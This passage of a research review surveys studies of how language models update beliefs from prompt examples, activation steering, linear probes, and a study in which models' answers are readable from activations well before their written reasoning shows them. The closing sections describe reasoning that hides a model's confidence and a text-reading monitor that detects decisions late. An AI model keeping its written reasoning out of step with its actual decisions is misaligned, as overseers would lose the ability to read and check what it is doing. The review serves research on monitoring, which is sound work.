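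Averaging is the most serious limitation for safety. In the coin-flip paper, Bigelow and colleagues had warned that averages over many samples can hide sudden changes. If the model switched abruptly in each of the 100 sequences, but at a different example each time, the average would still be a smooth curve. N* would then describe the middle of the group, and the model would switch much earlier in some conversations. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that the formula fits averages better than raw data.

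### Is steering a change of prior?

In log odds, steering adds a number to *b*. That number could represent a stronger prior or one extra piece of evidence, since both have the same effect on the posterior. Calling it a prior makes sense only if it stays the same however many examples the prompt contains.

One could test directly whether the two effects add up by including a term such as c·m·N^(1−α) in the formula and checking whether *c* is close to zero. Bigelow and colleagues report no such test and fit no competing formula. They infer from the quality of the overall fit that the effects add up. That fit probably rules out a large interaction near the transition, where changes in log odds are easy to see. An interaction could go unnoticed on the plateaus, because log odds of 4 and 6 both give a probability above 98%.

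A side experiment suggests that the prompt does matter to steering. The team computed new steering vectors from texts that already contained examples. The vectors' direction changed abruptly after the first example, and the new vectors had a weaker effect than the original when scaled to the same length. The activations that distinguish the persona therefore depend on context, even though the original vector kept working in long prompts.

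Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, give a different explanation of steering, which also covers the collapse at large strengths. They propose that training keeps a model's activations within a limited region and that later layers can reliably process only activations near it. Their formula, with simplified symbols, is

log odds = (k·m + h)·D(m) + c.

Here *h* measures how strongly the concept is present before steering, *k* is the effect of steering, and *c* is a constant. D(m) stands for how usable the activations still are. When steering is weak, D(m) is near 1 and the formula gives the same straight line as the belief-dynamics formula. D(m) shrinks as steering pushes the activations out of the region.

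Xu and colleagues also measured whether the output was still a valid response to the task, such as a readable restaurant review, favorable or not. Validity was highest near zero steering and declined as the strength grew. Their curves for the target concept explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings. This close fit is less surprising than it would be with fewer parameters, because each curve can have up to nine, whereas Bigelow and colleagues fitted a whole grid of strengths and examples with four.

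The two formulas differ on what strong steering does to the evidence from examples. If the examples in a prompt contribute to *h*, then a small D(m) cancels their evidence along with the effect of steering. If the two effects simply add, enough examples will always outweigh steering. The collapse to chance in long prompts supports Xu and colleagues on this point, although they did not vary the number of examples. Under their account, the Bayesian formula still describes behavior when steering is weak.

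### S-shaped curves without model selection

The coin-flip study treated sharp S-shaped curves as a sign of model selection, although ordinary averaging can produce them too. The belief-dynamics formula sets the probability of the persona's answer equal to the posterior probability of the persona. Averaging gives the same result when each concept predicts its own answer with certainty, so the formula's close fit weakens the case for selection. The curve also need not be very sudden. In the worked example without steering, the probability rises from 12% at 4 examples to 88% at 36.

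However, a good fit does not establish averaging. Soft selection, the compromise in the coin-flip paper, multiplies the log odds by its power τ. Multiplying *a*, *b* and *γ* by τ has exactly the same effect and leaves N* unchanged. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a fitted curve whether a model is averaging over strong evidence or leaning toward selection on weak evidence. To find out, they need a task where they can calculate the strength of the evidence independently, as with coin flips.

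### Do language models follow Bayes' rule at all?

Part of the case for the Bayesian view is a mathematical result that an ideal predictor trained on certain kinds of artificial text would learn from its prompt by implicit Bayesian inference. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that this does not prove that models treat arbitrary prompts in ordinary language the same way, so the question needs experiments.

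Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property, which exact Bayesian prediction must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a coin. It should give heads the same probability on the next flip as on a much later one, averaged over the flips it generates in between. If the average drifts, the model's own generated flips have changed its predictions about the coin. The martingale property is stricter than the averaging that holds automatically for outcome distributions, because it compares predictions for two different flips.

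The models tested included Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most passed when they generated 25 more flips, but failures were more common with 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but noted that they had used only small artificial datasets. Some failures on long sequences could come from small errors that accumulate.

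Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models react to the order of examples and so cannot be exactly Bayesian. They argue that researchers should measure how much worse the models' predictions are than an exact Bayesian's. After 256 binary observations, two Qwen2.5 models lost only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction by this measure (the outcome of a fair coin flip carries one bit). Simply counting frequencies works almost as well by then, so these figures are weak evidence of how the models make predictions. Short sequences provide better evidence, because the models' predictions there were clearly closer to the Bayesian ones than to raw frequencies. The belief-dynamics study cannot settle how Bayesian the models are, because it averages over random sequences of examples, which hides most effects of order.

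Another objection is that language models update unequally on good and bad results. In *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) had Claude 1.2 choose repeatedly between slot machines. They estimated that the model's expectation for the machine it chose moved 86% of the way toward a result that was better than expected, but only 8% of the way toward a worse one. The pattern reversed for machines the model had not chosen and disappeared when the prompt described someone else playing. Seven other models also learned more from good results.

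This asymmetry is weak evidence against Bayesian updating. An ideal observer should not learn more from an outcome because it is welcome, but the team inferred these rates from choices, and a good strategy for winning money can look asymmetric when we describe it with a simple learning rule. Schubert and colleagues trained small networks on the same tasks with a method known to produce nearly Bayes-optimal behavior, and these networks showed the same asymmetry. They therefore consider it rational in these tasks.

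Tests of how far evidence moves a model have given mixed results. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models' updates agreed better with Bayes' rule, but that every model tested updated too little. In the biased-coin tests by Samanta and colleagues, larger models often updated too much, so the direction of the error seems to depend on the task. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models deviated from Bayesian behavior even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates about their opponents became less Bayesian as games went on.

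Recent models also differ widely in how strongly they respond to the same evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured how 16 pieces of evidence changed models' belief in scientific hypotheses. On average, the evidence multiplied the odds of the true answer by about 2.7 for a version of Qwen3 and about 1.4 for Claude Opus 5. Such differences would appear in *γ* and *α* in the belief-dynamics formula, which is another reason to fit these parameters separately for each model and task.

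Even a perfect fit to behavior would not show whether a language model infers a concept or copies earlier text. Kowalyshyn and colleagues looked for both processes in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it word lists that traced random walks through a hidden grid, mixed with lists that traced walks around a hidden ring. The more ring text they included, the later the model shifted to the grid, which they interpret as competition between two hypotheses. But more ring text also leaves less grid text, so a model that only copied would show the same delay.

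Their steering experiment is stronger evidence. A vector made from the difference between grid and ring prompts moved the model's predictions toward the grid, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The vector was much less effective for word pairs that had never appeared together in the prompt, as expected if copying also played a part. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model probably does both.

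## Looking for beliefs inside the model: stories, number sequences and written reasoning

So far, a model's "belief" has meant a probability that researchers infer from its output. One could object that the word "belief" then adds nothing, because saying that a model believes a sequence repeats 011 might only mean that it tends to continue the sequence with 011.

Whether this objection succeeds depends partly on what a belief is. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) compare two views in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs if beliefs and desires best explain its behavior, whatever happens inside it. Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor, also require an internal state that represents the belief's content and plays the right part in producing behavior. Bigelow's behavioral experiments could partly satisfy an interpretationist,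 although they do not measure desires. A representationalist would need evidence from the network's activations.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether models have beliefs. They think the most serious objection to saying that models have beliefs is that small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's behavior. They are less troubled by an argument based on the philosopher Grace Helton's view that nobody can have a belief they are unable to revise. They reply that in-context learning is a form of revision.

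*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that everyday practice gives some reason to attribute beliefs to language models, as long as we understand belief in an undemanding way. It recommends more caution about consciousness. Bigelow's definition of belief is undemanding in this sense. To answer the objection, he and his colleagues only need to show that the probabilities they infer correspond to something in the network that influences its behavior.

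### What a probe can show

To look for such a state, researchers often train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from a network's activations. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation *z* by a weight *w* and adds up the results, plus a constant *c*:

prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + c.

Researchers fit the weights on one set of texts and test them on another. If the predictions are accurate, the activations contain information about the property in an easily readable form.

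A probe can find information in a network's activations that the network doesn't use. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7%. But the activations might have recorded only the moves, and the probes might have learned to compute the board from them. A linear probe is less open to this objection because it can do little computation of its own.

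A stronger test is to change the activations that the probe reads and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. When the researchers edited Othello-GPT's activations to represent a different board, its predicted moves changed accordingly.

### The mood of a story, sentence by sentence

In *Stories in Space* (2026), Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues applied both tests to beliefs that change as a model reads a story. In Bigelow's earlier experiments, each new example usually supported the same concept, but in a story, one sentence can be evidence for something and the next can be evidence against it.

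The study builds on the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces. A conceptual space has several dimensions and a measure of distance, and each concept is a region within it. The regions are convex, so anything between two examples of a concept is also an example of it. For emotions, one leading theory has two dimensions, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). Fear and anger are close together in this space, and both are far from happiness.

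A reader may be unsure where a story belongs in the space, so Bigelow and colleagues define a belief state as a probability distribution over the space. They define a belief trajectory as the sequence of belief states a reader has while going through the text.

To measure a trajectory, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B the beginning of a story and asked it to rate, from 0 to 10, how well an emotion applied. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the model's probability for each, and divided by 10. If the model split its probability equally between 6 and 8, the score would be 0.7. They did this after every sentence for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. In one story, a boy falls down a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped in a cave and frees them. The happiness score dropped when he fell, the sadness score rose when he found the creatures, and both changes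 reversed after the rescue.

The scores don't show how a model's belief is spread across the possible ratings, which is an important part of the theory. A model that is certain a story deserves a 5 scores 0.5, and so does a model split evenly between 0 and 10. Their measured trajectories would be the same even though their belief states are very different.

The stories came from SimpleStories, a collection of short machine-written stories. The team used 2,500 for training and 500 for testing. They trained linear probes to predict the scores from activations at the end of each sentence. They recorded these activations in a separate run in which the model saw only the story and no question. They also tested six genres and, as a control, an arbitrary set of six concepts that included animals and magic.

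| Measure | Emotions | Genres | Arbitrary set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical probe error, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Correlation between distances in ratings and in activations | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Correlation between closeness in ratings and steering spillover | 0.65 | 0.42 | not predictive |

An error of 0.09 is about 0.9 points on the 10-point scale. The activations therefore contain information about a story's mood before anyone asks about it. But the probes did nearly as well on the arbitrary set, so this may reflect general information about a story's content rather than anything specific to emotions. The error is also hard to judge because Bigelow and colleagues do not report how large it would be if the probes were replaced by always guessing the average score. If few stories are disgusting, for example, that guess would have a small error for disgust too.

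### Do the ratings and activations have the same structure?

The table's second row compares two maps of the concepts, one made from the ratings and one from the activations. For each map, Bigelow and colleagues took the sentences with the highest scores for each concept, reduced the data to two dimensions and found each concept's average position. They then measured the distance between every pair of concepts. The distances between emotions in the ratings map also correlated at 0.93 with distances from a 1977 study in which people rated emotion words for valence and arousal.

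These correlations are high, but six concepts give only 15 pairs, and the pairs are not independent because each concept appears in five of them. Even with independent pairs, a gap as large as the one between 0.92 and 0.71 would arise by chance about 9% of the time. A simple contrast between pleasant and unpleasant could also explain much of the match with human ratings, because it would separate happiness from sadness, anger, fear and disgust.

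The arbitrary set differs more clearly in the steering results. When the team steered the model toward sadness, its ratings for anger also rose and its ratings for happiness fell. Steering toward one emotion generally had more effect on emotions close to it in the ratings map, but in the arbitrary set, distance did not predict the effect.

However, the correlations for spillover may be too high. The p-value reported for genres, 0.01, matches a calculation over all 36 pairs of steered and rated concepts, including the six that pair a concept with itself. In those six, the distance is zero and the effect should be large simply because steering works, so a fairer test of spillover would leave them out.

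A direction that predicts a model's behavior well may be a poor one for changing it. Steering vectors made from differences between average activations, as in the belief-dynamics experiments, worked when applied to a single layer. Vectors made from the probes' weights changed the activations at first, but the effect disappeared within a few layers and the ratings stayed the same. Steering several neighboring layers at once solved the problem, and Bigelow and colleagues think that later layers had been correcting the change. It is also possible that the probes' weights did not match the direction the model uses, because a probe can rely on any pattern that improves its predictions.

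A rating of a story's mood is also a narrow kind of belief, because no fact about the world makes a sadness rating of 7 right and a rating of 4 wrong. The team did not calculate how much each sentence should have changed the ratings, so the study does not test whether the model follows Bayes' rule. Bigelow and colleagues describe the work as a first step and note that their concepts apply to a whole story, not to a particular character.

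### Curved representations of number sequences

With numbers, researchers can compare a model's predictions with a known correct answer. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and seven colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, or bell curve. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities show its whole predicted distribution. After about 100 numbers, this distribution closely matched the true one.

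Sarfati and colleagues call these beliefs posteriors, but strictly speaking, a posterior here would be a distribution over possible means and standard deviations rather than over the next number. The difference is hard to see in long lists. After 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, an ideal observer would know the mean to within about 10. That uncertainty would widen the predictions only from a standard deviation of 100 to about 100.5.

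The team also changed the distribution partway through a list, switching its mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. Llama's average prediction moved quickly to the new mean, while the spread of its predictions grew and took about 300 numbers to return to normal. If Llama had weighted all the numbers equally, its average prediction would have been only about 392 by then. It must therefore have given more weight to recent numbers or responded to the change in some other way.

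Next, the team compared the activations for means between 300 and 700, keeping the standard deviation at 100. The activations lay along a smooth curve. To move the model's prediction from 300 to 500 with ordinary steering, the team added half of the vector from the average activation for 300 to the average for 700. This moved the activations off the curve, and predictions centered on 500 had far too wide a spread. When the team steered along the curve instead, the spread stayed much closer to 100.

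This side effect comes from how the model encodes its predictions, since normal distributions can be averaged without it. If we average the logarithms of the probabilities for two normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and the same spread, then rescale, we get exactly a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and that same spread. Sarfati and colleagues found similar structures in several other models, but only for numbers.

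In their belief-dynamics formula, Bigelow and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a straight direction. This can be approximately true despite these results, because a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. In the number experiments, a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from 350 worked fairly well for nearby means but less well for distant ones. Curvature might help explain why the formula fails when steering is strong, though the number study did not test personas.

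A more practical concern is that the formula tracks only the probability of the persona's answer. In the number experiments, someone who checked only the mean would have thought the steering had worked perfectly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), on which Bigelow is eighth of 16 authors, also found that straight-line steering gave less natural outputs than steering along the curve.

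### Do activations reveal paths not taken?

A model halfway through an answer could still finish it in several ways. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, on which Bigelow is the last of four authors, tested whether a model's activations carry information about those alternatives. The team resampled answers from Llama-3.2-3B to estimate the outcome distribution at each token, then trained linear probes to predict that distribution from the activations at the same token.

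The text alone gives clues about the final answer, so the team also trained probes on the activations of another model, Gemma-2-2B, on the same text. They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In layer 8, the average error was 0.11 with Llama's own activations and 0.19 with Gemma's. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85.

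Llama's activations therefore seem to contain some information that Gemma's do not. But Gemma's activations provided about nine-tenths of the improvement over the 0.85 baseline, so most of the useful information was available from the text. The rest could also reflect the smaller Gemma model's weaker understanding of the text. The team used only ten mathematics problems and tested the probes on held-out positions within those same problems. Neighboring positions often have similar outcome distributions, so this is a fairly easy test.

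A second experiment compared the outcome distribution with the effect of steering. In one problem, Llama had to calculate the percentage of profit or loss on a book. The correct answer was a 3% profit, but Llama's answer shifted toward a 3% loss when it wrote the word "loss". Steering toward the correct answer often worked before that word and almost never worked after it. Across positions in the text, steering success had a correlation of 0.57 with the answer's original probability, both measured on logarithmic scales.

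This fits the additive formula, in which modest steering barely changes a probability near zero. A simpler explanation may be that once the text has described the result as a loss, an answer of "profit" would contradict it.

Later studies have developed both ideas. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) used activations from the first few tokens to predict whether steering would succeed, scoring about 0.7 out of 1 on new concepts. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) found that activations during reasoning predict later behavior, but that the predictive features differ from those researchers usually use for steering.

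### Answers that appear before the reasoning

If activations can reveal a model's answer early, researchers can check whether its written reasoning shows the answer just as early. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Bigelow is the fifth of eight authors. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions.

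At many points in each text, the team tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe used the activations so far.
- Forced answering interrupted the model and made it choose an option.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and either named the answer the model was heading for or replied that it was too early to tell.

An ordinary linear probe, which reads one token at a time, averaged only 32% accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, slightly better than chance. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each earlier token, reached 88%. Information about the answer was therefore present, but not at every token. When the team trained an attention probe on random answers, its accuracy fell to 28%.

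On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were often right from the start, while the monitor's accuracy caught up later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, meaning the model keeps writing as if it were working out an answer without revealing its confidence in one. They measured this by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy improved over the course of the text. A difference near zero means both improved at about the same rate.

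| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Some of the gap arises because the team told the monitor to wait for clear signs of a decision. But the instructions were the same for both sets of questions, so they alone cannot explain why the gap was much larger on the easier set.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's responses illustrate the difference. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in one answer was above 90% throughout. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted an answer based on an old version of the language. When the reasoning turned to the newer version, both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

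A model that keeps reasoning after its first answer could be checking that answer, though the word "performative" may suggest pretense. When the team stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of its original accuracy, so the later reasoning had improved a few answers.

Boppana and colleagues also looked at moments when the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. They write in the abstract that these occurred "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction changed substantially, but their counts show a weaker pattern. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux responses, such moments made up 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% otherwise. The team also found that these moments did not consistently come before or after changes in the probe's prediction.

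The main implication for safety is that a monitor that reads only a model's reasoning may detect a decision late, especially when the model needs little reasoning to make it. This kind of monitoring is better suited to harder tasks, because the model may have to work toward its decision in the text. Boppana and colleagues recommend monitoring activations as well, but they tested exam answers rather than harmful plans, and their probes chose among four known options. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) moves closer to realistic decisions by using activations to detect when a reasoning model will use a tool.

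### When behavior and activations disagree

Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a model's answers might vary between prompts because it has no stable beliefs, or because it has beliefs but does not always report them. The answers alone may not be enough to tell which is true. In principle, a probe could help if it found a stable internal signal for what the model treats as true, but researchers still disagree about whether existing probes have found one.

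Most of the probes in these studies cannot settle such a dispute because researchers trained them to predict behavior. If Llama's sadness ratings misrepresented its internal state, a probe trained on those ratings would reproduce the error. Agreement between a probe and behavior is more convincing when changing the activations also changes the behavior, as in the story experiments.

Two ways of measuring the same belief can give different results. Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy stayed high throughout the reasoning, but the accuracy of forced answering fell in the second half. They suggest that an interrupted model may give whatever answer its current step makes plausible, rather than the one it would have reached by finishing its reasoning. Resampling full continuations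 from the same points could test this explanation.
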